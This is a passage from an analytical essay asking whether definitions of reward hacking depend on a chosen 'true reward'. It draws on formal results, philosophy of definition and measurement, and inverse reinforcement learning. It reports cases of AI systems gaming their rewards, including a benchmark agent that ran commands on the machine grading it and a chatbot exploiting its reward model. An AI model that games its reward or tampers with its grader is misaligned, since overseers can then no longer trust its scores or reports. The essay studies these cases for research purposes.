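The theorem's condition is needed because the correlation depends only on what the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount. The researchers see this as an advantage, since average speed can then be a reasonable proxy even though it fails badly on a blocked on-ramp. But it also means the correlation can't distinguish a new solution from a new exploit. They do not draw this conclusion, but a small example not in their paper shows why it follows.

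Suppose a task lasts one step and the base policy chooses actions a and b equally often. Both the proxy and the true reward give 0 for a and 1 for b. A third action, c, is possible, but the base policy never takes it. The proxy gives 2 for c, and the true reward for c could be either 3 or −1.

| Action | How often the base policy takes it | Proxy | True reward if c is a discovery | True reward if c is an exploit |
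|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | never | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The base policy's true return is 0.5 in both cases, and training on the proxy produces a policy that always takes c. If the true reward for c is 3, the true return rises to 3, which is an improvement. If it is −1, the true return falls to −1, which is a hack. Both cases have the same base policy, proxy and trained policy, and the correlation is 1 in both because the proxy and true reward match exactly on a and b. Only the true reward for c differs, so it alone determines whether the result counts as a hack.

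The result changes only a little if the base policy occasionally takes c. If it takes c once in a hundred steps and otherwise splits its choices equally between a and b, the correlation is about 0.99 when c is a discovery and 0.83 when it is an exploit. Measuring this difference requires knowing the true reward for c, and the proxy passes either way because both correlations are positive.

The penalty doesn't help in the original example, because the recommended strength, λ, is 0 when the correlation is 1. Only the theorem's condition excludes c, and it does so whether c is worth 3 or −1. *Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that its guarantee can't deliver an improvement that requires doing something the base policy never does.

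This affects creative solutions in particular, since people tend to call a solution creative when others would not have tried it. Suppose AlphaGo's base policy were professional play, and professionals never played a fifth-line shoulder hit in such a position. The guarantee would then not cover Move 37 or any exploit that professionals had never tried.

One could drop the true reward and call a policy a hack whenever it does something the base policy never does. This criterion would not depend on intent, because applying it requires only a log of both policies' actions. It would flag the blocked on-ramp, assuming human drivers never stop there indefinitely. But it would also flag Move 37, because it detects novelty and can't distinguish discoveries from exploits.

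### Assuming the worst, or asking someone

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) handle the missing information by training a policy to do as well as possible under the worst-case true reward among those with a given correlation with the proxy. They note that for states and actions the base policy never visits, the constraints on the true reward "become vacuous", so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. In the example, this amounts to assuming that c is an exploit. That may be sensible for a policy that gives people insulin, but the method would reject c even when c is really worth 3.

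They recognise that such training can be too cautious. One remedy is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible rewards and can give some information about an unfamiliar action if its features are familiar. But someone has to choose the features. In the pandemic task, the true reward includes political cost and the proxy omits it. When Liu and colleagues scored policies using features absent from training, the version that relied on known features lost much of its advantage.

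They also found that the original penalty works less reliably than the theorem might suggest. Some policies trained with it still visited states and actions that the base policy never visited, because the network that estimates visit ratios had too little training. Training the network for longer reduced the problem, but they leave the reliable handling of rare or unseen cases to future work. In their rerun of the pandemic task, a policy trained with the original penalty had a true return of −12.84, compared with −12.01 for the base policy and −11.01 for their own pessimistic method. Because the policy trained with the original penalty did worse than the base policy, it was reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, even though the penalty was meant to prevent this.

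Both methods also need a value for r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of states and actions for which someone has supplied the true reward.

Another approach is to let the policy try c and then ask whether the result was good. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does roughly this. It trains a policy on the proxy, pairs its runs with runs of a base policy, and collects judgements about which run in each pair is better. It then adds a correction to the proxy, mainly lowering the reward for behaviour the proxy had overrated, and repeats the process.

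Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, the corrected reward is no longer hackable relative to the base policy under the definition from *Correlated Proxies*. This means that the corrected reward's optimal policy does at least as well as the base policy on the true reward. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the judgements contain no errors, reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, and cover every pairing of the two policies' possible runs.

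The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including training on the original proxy with the kinds of penalty from *Correlated Proxies*, an approach that did badly when the base policy was poor. Because a policy can try unfamiliar behaviour and have it judged, this method could keep c if c is a discovery and reject it if it is an exploit. But the judgements separate the two, and in these experiments a computer generated them from the true reward because asking human experts would have cost too much.

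### A true reward that could be hacked

The RLHF row of the table has no result for training on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* says it left this out because the reward "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". The true reward was the larger of the two reward models, and a large reward model can also give high scores to bad answers.

If the larger model is the true reward R, the researchers' own definition makes it impossible to hack. Training on R means using a proxy equal to R, and an optimal policy for R can't have a lower return on R than the base policy. To conclude that a policy had hacked the larger model, the researchers must have judged its answers by some other standard, which they don't name. They may have just read the answers, since they write elsewhere that nonsensical output clearly identifies a hacked proxy.

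In an additional test, the researchers judged reward hacking by GPT-4o-mini's preferences instead of the reward model that serves as the true reward in the main experiment. They had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, compare answers from the trained chatbots with answers from the base policy. Over five training runs with the χ² penalty, the trained chatbot won between 51.98 and 53.98 percent of comparisons. With the KL penalty, the range was 11.93 to 53.75 percent, and the researchers describe one of these runs as reward hacking.

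None of this undermines the fall from 16.37 to 9.16 in the table, because the chatbot in that experiment trained only on the small reward model and so had no direct incentive to exploit the larger model's particular mistakes. A reward model can be good for evaluating policies trained on something else and still be a poor target for training. But then the larger model is a "true" reward only for chatbots that haven't trained on it, and the researchers needed some further idea of a good answer to discover that limit.

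## Are these definitions circular, or only relative?

The relocation charge has three possible meanings. The first is that people define the true reward in terms of the hack, which makes the definition circular. The second is that the definition is sound but leaves the hard judgement to whoever supplies the true reward. The third is that any true reward a person writes down is just another proxy. These arguments need different premises, and not all of the premises hold.

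### Does the hack define the true reward?

The argument for circularity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The true reward is whichever reward function gives hacks a low return.
2. Nobody can identify that function without already knowing which behaviours are hacks.
3. So nobody can use the true reward to find out which behaviours are hacks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is false of the formal definitions. In both the hackable-pair and base-policy definitions, R is a variable that can stand for any reward function.

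Philosophers can test a definition for circularity with a criterion called eliminability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains, a definition should let a reader replace any statement containing the new term with an equivalent one that doesn't use it. Under the base-policy definition, "this policy is reward hacking" becomes "this policy was optimised for a proxy that correlates with R under the base policy, and its return on R is lower than the base policy's". A reader can apply the replacement without knowing what "hacking" means. For example, the household robot's R gives one point for each item in its proper place, so it needs only a list of places.

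Looser wording can make a definition circular again. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes hacking as maximising the proxy "by exploiting loopholes", with poor performance on R as the result. The phrase adds nothing if a loophole is just a way of scoring that R doesn't reward, but if it means a way of cheating, readers need to know what cheating is before they can use the definition. The paper's R also rewards complete and sound reasoning, which its hacks lack. This choice of R is convenient but not circular, because a person can check whether an argument is sound without asking whether it is a hack. The check is harder when the written reasoning is a plausible fabrication, because R then has to depend on how the model really reached its answer.

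Even a truly circular definition can settle some cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is therefore G, and Xenocrates, whom the definition never mentions, is not. But if we suppose that Plato is G, the definition confirms it, and if we suppose that he isn't, it confirms that too. (Either supposition about Aristotle contradicts itself.)

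A badly written true reward could treat the Lego arm the same way as Plato. Suppose a hack is any behaviour that scores 0 under the true reward R. Suppose also that R gives 1 for stacking a brick, 0 for breaking one, and, for any other behaviour, 0 if it is a hack and 1 if it isn't. Then stacking is fine and breaking the brick is a hack, but the flip is a hack only if we start by assuming it is. The definition therefore doesn't settle the flip, which is the case that made people want a definition.

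### Who makes the judgement?

The argument for relocation doesn't depend on a circle:

1. Two people can agree about the environment, the proxy, the base policy and everything a system did, and still disagree about whether it was hacking.
2. A true-reward definition gives them different verdicts only if they use different true rewards.
3. So the choice of true reward settles their disagreement, and the definition doesn't make that choice.

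Both premises hold. Logicians have a standard way to show this kind of dependence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Alessandro Padoa. To show that a theory doesn't fix the meaning of a term, they find two interpretations of the theory that differ only in that term. The action that a base policy never takes provides such a pair, because its true reward could be either 3 or −1. Neither formal definition uses Padoa's method itself.

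Eliminability is also relative to what the encyclopedia calls a ground language, the terms that people can already use. The base-policy definition passes the test if those terms include R, but fails if they cover only the environment, the policies and the proxy.

Designers can move the judgement out of the reward, for example by using constrained reinforcement learning, in which they set limits on what a system may do. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this "simply shifts the difficulty" to choosing the constraints and their weights. Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a badly constrained environment, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints together specify a task. The makers of CoastRunners could have stopped the circling by awarding points for progress or by closing off the lagoon, but either way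 someone would have had to decide that circling didn't count as racing.

Relocation therefore correctly describes true-reward definitions, but it is an objection to them only if a definition of reward hacking ought to make this choice itself.

### Is every true reward another proxy?

The regress argument concerns any true reward that somebody writes down:

1. A written reward may always differ from what people really want.
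2. Where it differs, a system could score well on it while doing something nobody wants.
3. So the written reward is itself a proxy, and judging it takes a further true reward, which may also be wrong.
4. So no written reward can give a verdict on whether a behaviour is a hack.

The chatbot experiment in which the "true" reward model could itself be hacked is a clear example of premises 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, that rewards learned from people are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, but validation also requires a standard.

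The argument fails at the step from 3 to 4. If blocking an on-ramp lengthens the average commute, then blocking it is worse by that measure, even if a better measure would also count noise and accidents. So a verdict relative to a stated R is still correct, even though the regress rules out a final one.

The regress still matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, unhackability is not transitive. Their cleaning robot example illustrates this with slightly different numbers. Suppose a household values cleaning its attic, bedroom and kitchen at [1, 1.5, 3]. A manager simplifies this to [1, 1, 2] and calls it the true reward, and an engineer trains the robot on [1, 1, 1]. If each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, the engineer's proxy is unhackable relative to the manager's reward, and the manager's reward is unhackable relative to the household's. But the engineer's proxy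 is hackable relative to the household's values, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 to 1), while the household prefers the kitchen (3 to 2.5). The manager's reward gives both options 2, so it doesn't reverse the household's ranking and the engineer's proxy doesn't reverse the manager's.

### Past judgements and new behaviour

A natural way to end the regress is to say that the true reward is whatever the designer meant all along, not a written formula. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* contains a well-known difficulty for this kind of answer. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes the central remark, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because people can make any course of action fit the rule. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that the paradox arises if following a rule is only a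 matter of interpreting it, since some interpretation will fit whatever a person does.

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the rule-following problem in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells them that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum they had done before this one fits both functions.

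The person might reply that they learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction too. Kripke also rejects the replies that addition is the simpler hypothesis and that the person was always disposed to answer 125. A person's dispositions don't cover numbers too large to handle, and they determine only what the person would say, not what they ought to say. Better evidence wouldn't help, because the sceptic already allows the person perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind.

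*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this argument to tests of AI models, where a finite run of correct answers doesn't show which rule a model has learned. None of these works discusses true rewards, but a similar argument applies to true rewards too. Before the Lego arm flipped its brick, everything its designers had approved was consistent with a reward for stacking, but equally with a reward for stacking in familiar cases and for the height of the bottom face whenever the brick is upside down. When a designer sees the flip and says "that isn't what I meant", the earlier approvals don't prove the designer right. Saying that the designer would have rejected the flip if asked beforehand doesn't settle the matter either, because people give different answers when they are tired, hurried or well informed, and choosing which answer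 counts requires another standard.

This doesn't show that designers never mean anything in particular. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild" and finds it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* summarises Kripke's own solution as the view that a continuation is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction, not because of some inner fact. People soon correct anyone who answers 5 to 68 + 57, and they will also correct anyone who flips a brick when asked to stack it.

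The practice helps less with new behaviour, because people have had no chance to agree about it. METR's evaluators were unsure whether searching for a nonexistent answer key was cheating. Some Go players thought Move 37 was a mistake, but players later adopted the idea behind it. The designer's intent is therefore a reasonable guide to familiar behaviour, but it is least definite for unprecedented behaviour, where a definition of reward hacking would be most useful.

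### Why a relation may be enough

A defender of the formal definitions can accept that they move the problem of drawing the line to the choice of true reward, and deny that this is a fault. Skalse and colleagues introduce hackability as "a binary relation between reward functions". The defender can argue that any such relation needs two things to compare, as "taller than" needs two people, so needing a second reward function is not a flaw in the definition.

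Measurement error is a closer comparison. JCGM's *measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines error as a measured value minus a reference value. This definition doesn't specify how long any particular table is, but nobody thinks that makes it circular. According to the entry, the error is known if the reference is an agreed or very precise value, but unknown if the reference is the one true value of the quantity.

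Researchers use true rewards in both ways. In the traffic experiments, R is a formula that a computer can evaluate. In the theorem behind the χ² penalty, R is unknown, and the bound holds for every R with the required correlation. JCGM adds that the concept can't be used in both ways at once. The same caution makes sense for reward hacking, because a method can do well on an agreed R in a simulator without having been checked against the unknown R that its users care about.

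The comparison is limited because lengths share a unit and rewards don't. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats reward hacking much like measurement error. It defines hacking as a case where the proxy reward for some state and action is far higher than the true reward, which is "not directly accessible". Suppose the true reward is never negative and the proxy is always a thousand times the true reward. This definition then counts the proxy's overestimate of every positive reward as hacking. But the two functions rank all policies identically, so training on either favours the same behaviour. The definition of a hackable pair avoids this problem by comparing rankings, and the base-policy definition does so by standardising each reward before calculating the correlation.

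Leaving R unspecified also allows general theorems. The proof that almost every pair of rewards is hackable would be much less useful if it applied only to rewards for clean kitchens. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the definition of a hackable pair in a proof without specifying the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same relation to two models of how an environment behaves. One model could be a learned simulation and the other the real environment. Physics would then determine the second model, but somebody would still have to choose the reward that both models share. This suggests that people argue about true-reward definitions because they disagree about where R should come from, not because the definitions are relational.

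Whether a relation is enough also depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive definitions, which should fit existing usage, from explications, which keep a term's central uses and may depart from the others. For example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition has consequences that nobody associated with pairs, but it meets the needs mathematicians have for them. By the same standard, the base-policy definition could be a good explication even though it counts a merely incompetent robot as a reward hacker.

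Skalse and colleagues ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, beginning with the simpler question of when doing so could make behaviour worse. They never claim to separate creativity from exploitation. Their introduction mentions an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Some engineers would call this ingenious, but Skalse and colleagues list it as an unintended outcome before they define anything, so that verdict doesn't come from their mathematics.

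*Correlated Proxies* is more ambitious because it sets a threshold for hacking and checks the result against familiar cases. It therefore claims to draw a line, and a poor fit with ordinary usage is a fair objection to it. But the paper also describes the true reward as "underlying the system designer's intent", so it doesn't claim to draw the line without relying on intent. The charge that these definitions only relocate the line applies mainly to people who cite them as if they were an objective test.

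### When the dependence is harmless

Anyone who can choose R freely can get whatever verdict they like. Three conditions prevent this:

- Someone fixes the true reward before seeing the behaviour.
- They obtain it without asking whether the behaviour is a hack.
- They apply it by means that the system cannot influence.

Scientists face a similar problem with instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an experiment that uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer itself works only if mercury expands, but experimenters can avoid circularity by calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on thermal expansion. The standard needs support from somewhere other than the claim it is used to test.

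Average commute time can meet all three conditions. A road authority could adopt it years before anyone trains a self-driving car, for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. Suppose 90 drivers are on the motorway and 10 join from an on-ramp. With human driving, the motorway trips take 20 minutes and the on-ramp trips take 22, so the average is 20.2. Now suppose two policies trained to maximise average speed both hold cars back on the ramp and cut motorway trips to 18 minutes.

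| Policy | Motorway trip (minutes) | On-ramp trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 20 | 22 | 20.2 | base policy |
| Short hold | 18 | 30 | 19.2 | not a hack |
| Long block | 18 | 60 | 22.2 | hack |

The verdict changes when trips from the ramp take longer than 40 minutes. Nobody chose that number or decided in advance that holding cars on a ramp is cheating. Some real on-ramps have traffic lights that hold cars back for the same reason as the first policy. Here the definition separates a useful trick from a similar-looking harmful one, using a standard that doesn't refer to ramps.

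The authority still made a judgement when it chose an average, since an average lets many small gains outweigh a few large losses. But it was judging how to weigh drivers' time, not whether this policy was hacking. The standard may still be vague in places, such as whether to count a driver who gives up and goes home. If the authority decides that only after seeing the traffic jam, it has set part of the standard too late.

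An experiment is more convincing when its result could have gone either way. The traffic task comes from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan's team built proxy rewards for several environments and tested whether optimising them led to hacking. It did in five of nine settings.

The self-driving cars affect how long commutes take, but they must not affect how those times are recorded. A roadside camera would meet this requirement, but arrival times reported by the cars would not. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair faulty computer systems, describes a real failure of this kind. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run commands on the machine that graded its work.

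*Incident-Arena* also labels hacks after the runs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, uses written rubrics to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.85 count as exploits. Applying a rule after the runs is harmless if the rule was written before them. But the judge uses these rubrics to look for strategies meant to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, which is close to judging whether the behaviour is a hack. The scores may be a good way to find hacks, but they aren't independent evidence of where the line is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state their rule for what counts as an exploit. If reports also stated when the rule was written, readers could check whether it came before the behaviour.

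Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion controller that held plasma stable for two seconds but used coils in a way that strained the machine. The example shows what can go wrong when the true reward is defined after a surprising result. Suppose the true reward had been one point per second of stability, and an ordinary controller managed one second. The new controller would then have a return of 2, compared with the ordinary controller's 1. After seeing the strain, the team might add a penalty for it. A penalty of 0.5 would leave the new controller ahead with 1.5, while a penalty of 1.5 would bring it down to 0.5 and make it a hack. Someone who sets the penalty already knowing these results is also deciding whether the controller counts as a hack.

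The physicists surely never wanted a damaged machine, even if nobody had written that into a formula. If the machine's specifications already gave a maximum load for the coils, the team could base the penalty on that limit, and whether the first run counted as a hack would no longer depend on their reaction to it. Without such a record, the revised reward is weak evidence that the first run was a hack.

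A revised true reward can still be better than the one it replaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hasok Chang's account of how people developed thermometers from their rough sense of hot and cold, then used them to correct that sense. Chang calls each such round of revision an "epistemic iteration" and argues that the circle is not vicious because each round improves on the previous standard. A team can revise a true reward in the same way, provided it keeps the new version fixed while judging the next controller.

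## Can the true reward be found without asking what anyone wanted?

A road authority can set a true reward before anyone trains a self-driving car, but it still has to decide what to measure. Some definitions make it explicit that this decision depends on what someone intended. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), for example, calls the true reward "the intended reward" and assumes that the agent can't observe it.

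If an outsider could work out R just by watching people, the definition could drop the word "intended". R would still describe what somebody wants, but a computer could calculate it from recordings, and nobody would have to judge anyone's aims. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by starting with a policy, usually a person's, and looking for the reward behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. This is difficult because people make mistakes, so the outsider has to separate what they want from how well they pursue it.

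### One choice, three rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the outsider already knows what the person would do in every possible state, which is all of π, so more observation can't help.

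Suppose someone can either stack a brick or flip it over, and always stacks it. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for stacking | Reward for flipping | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | stacks |
| Contrary: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | stacks |
| Indifferent: stacks whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | stacks |

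The three pairs predict the same behaviour but have different implications for whether the Lego arm failed. Suppose the arm's proxy rewards flipping more than stacking. If the person is rational, the proxy ranks the two actions in the wrong order and the flip is a failure. If the person is contrary, they want flipping and the proxy ranks the actions correctly. If they are indifferent, neither action is better.

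Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output π for every reward function.

This is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two different rewards may favour the same behaviour in one environment, but watching a rational person in enough other environments can distinguish them. Watching someone in more environments can't show whether they are rational or contrary, because a contrary person does the opposite of what they want in every environment.

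### Why simplicity doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does little to rule out the contrary person, even though that person seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Applying p to R gives π and takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a short program can also turn π into any of the pairs in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. All three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation.

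Simplicity also fails to rule out the opposite of a sensible explanation. If a planner p and a reward R sensibly explain someone's behaviour, then reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back gives the same behaviour and adds only a little code. That small difference in length can still matter. Under a rule that halves the probability for each extra bit, a program ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But which program is shorter can depend on the programming language, and the choice of language is not evidence about the person.

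Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the pairs in the table. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. This conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because simplicity already gives no way to choose between an account and its reverse.

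Looking inside someone's head might reveal their reward better than watching their behaviour. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she calls rather than folds. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have decided from his confident play that his hand is better. In this position, the two rewards are exact negatives. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might reveal which calculation she used, but only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that. An outsider would also have to work out what the parts of Alice's brain stand for.

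Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be. They conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. People guess what others want all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### A shower and a cake

A learning system usually has another source of evidence, the reward signal itself. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model a signal that may be wrong. Each state s has a true reward R(s), and a corruption function C determines the reward that the system observes:

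R̃(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The corruption may come from a broken sensor, a software bug, a badly chosen score or tampering by the system. Skalse and colleagues call corrupted and uncorrupted rewards "exactly analogous" to proxy and true rewards. For the circling boat, the corruption function C raises the observed reward in the lagoon. Everitt and colleagues say the true reward could be the boat's final position or its finishing time, depending on "the designers' intentions".

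"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem, meaning that no method succeeds without assumptions. If every true reward and every kind of corruption of the observed reward are possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret here is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for someone who knows the true reward.

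One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Suppose the robot has ten minutes and observes a reward of 1 per minute both in the shower and while baking a cake.

| How the robot spends ten minutes | Observed reward | True reward if the shower signal is faulty | True reward if the cake signal is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
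| All in the shower | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All baking | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half on each | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The robot observes the same rewards whichever signal is faulty. If it spends all its time on one activity, it may lose all 10 points. Splitting its time evenly loses 5 points in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The proof generalises this by pairing each true reward, R, with its mirror image, 1 − R, and adjusting the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. Any gain under one true reward is then matched by a loss under the other. An unexpectedly high score therefore doesn't show by itself whether a system has found a good new strategy, like Move 37, or a corrupted reward, like the faulty shower.

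Knowing that faults are rare isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of tasks where at most two states are faulty, the system can reach any state, and at least half the risky states are worth 0.5 or more. For nearly any starting beliefs, a system that uses all its evidence to maximise expected true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step.

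They also consider a system that picks at random from the high-scoring states instead of always going to the highest-scoring one. In similarly easy tasks with at most 0.1 percent of states faulty, its average loss is no more than about 0.06. This works only because faulty states are rare, so a random pick usually misses them. It would also usually miss a single state that was a brilliant discovery.

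### Reports from elsewhere

Part of the robot's problem is that it learns about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which a system in one state can receive a report about the reward in another state. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time.

If at most one place gives faulty reports, three reports on the shower from different places determine its value, because at least two are correct and correct reports agree. In general, if at most q places are faulty, reports from more than 2q different places are enough. A single report from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions, and the system can get from any state to any other, it can learn the whole true reward in a finite expected time.

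This avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't show where R comes from. In the model, a report is correct if it equals R. Whether the kitchen microphone works is a factual question that a technician can test, but treating the answer of the person in the kitchen as R is a claim about whose wishes count. Everitt and colleagues accept that, without a limit on faults, a system can't distinguish a world with no faults from one in which the reports from every place are wrong in the same way. They add that mistaken human judgements probably need different assumptions from broken sensors.

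Shared mistakes are a particular risk with new behaviour. If most Go professionals had thought Move 37 was a mistake, a vote among them would have given it a low reward, however many voted.

### What modest assumptions add

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann think data might determine the rest, given a few assumptions about how people plan. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, test how much two such assumptions reveal about someone who is still learning what they like.

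The weaker assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the other actions are worth. The method for the simplest case predicts a reward that gives all its value to whatever the person did last. Every other action gets none, whether it is a discovery like Move 37 or an exploit like a flipped brick, so the method can't separate the two.

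The stronger assumption is that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward), and that their estimates approach the true rewards over time, so they come to choose better actions more often. Suppose β is 1 and someone ends up stacking the brick 73 percent of the time and flipping it 27 percent. Stacking must then be worth about 1 more than flipping, since 73/27 and e are both about 2.7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards in this way if the rewards' total is known.

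The frequencies are facts about behaviour, but the model also requires that β is not negative. If β were −1, the same frequencies would mean that stacking is worth 1 less than flipping, and the person would be contrary again. The recordings fit either sign, so choosing a positive β means assuming that people tend to do what they want. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it is a claim about wants.

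The formula has a more practical problem with creative behaviour, because it treats rarely chosen actions as bad ones. Fitting it to professional Go games from before Move 37 would give shoulder hits on the fifth line a low value, but the players had underestimated those moves.

Some of these assumptions can be checked. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real human data differ from data generated by the standard models. For example, people discount the future and respond to risk in ways that most models leave out. But measuring such a difference doesn't show whether it belongs in the reward or the planner. Someone who takes £50 today over £60 next month may really care more about today (reward) or may be making a mistake (planner).

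One could instead learn the planner from people whose rewards are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes, but someone then has to supply those rewards. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a similar objection to assuming a general form for human values, such as a utility function, and using data only to fill in the details. It argues that choosing the form is already a normative commitment.

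*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a better way to handle new behaviour. It argues that many values are means to other values, so an observer can infer values that nobody has displayed. If Miriam gets a flu shot, she probably values being vaccinated, and therefore probably values not having the flu. The same reasoning extends to outcomes that have never happened.

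This approach can give the usual verdicts on the arm and AlphaGo. If the designers want a stack, a flipped brick is worth nothing to them, however novel. If Go players want to win, a move that helps them win is valuable even if nobody has played it before. But the observer has to know which values are means and which are ends. Move 37 is a discovery if professionals play conventional moves in order to win, but not if they value conventional play for its own sake, as the Go teacher does. Their earlier games could fit both accounts, so the observer has to decide what the players wanted in order to choose between them.

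### When several candidates agree

Identifying the exact true reward may be unnecessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if all the rewards that fit the evidence lead to the same outcome. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related proof that a reward inferred from sufficiently varied environments can transfer to new ones even if it isn't fully identified. Similarly, we could say a policy is reward hacking without knowing the true reward if it does worse than the base policy on every reward that fits the evidence.

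*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the remaining candidate rewards the feasible set and shows how it depends on what is assumed about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, the set contains only rewards on which no policy beats the demonstrator. This assumption rules out creative improvement. If the demonstrators were Go professionals, no reward in the set could rate AlphaGo's play above theirs. A looser assumption is that the demonstrator's return is within t of the best possible, which leaves room for an improvement of up to t. But recordings of the demonstrator don't reveal t, because it measures how far people fall short of what they want.

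They also calculate how far the candidates can disagree. In their simulation, a person assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and an algorithm has to estimate how much the person prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence (demonstrations and comparisons), the feasible answers still range from −0.62 to 1.02. If steering left were the base policy, steering right would be better under some candidates and worse under others. More evidence could narrow the range if the assumptions behind it are right.

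In the boat example, final position and finishing time both rank endless circling below finishing the race, so nobody has to choose between them to call circling a failure. But the game's own score is also a candidate for the true reward, and circling does very well on it. Someone has to exclude the score, and they do so because people want the boat to finish.

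## Can a breached boundary mark a hack?

Another approach counts a behaviour as a hack if the system obtained its score through a forbidden path, such as altering the scorer or reading hidden answers. An auditor could apply this criterion from a log of files and commands, without considering what the score was supposed to represent or what anyone wanted.

### Tampering and gaming

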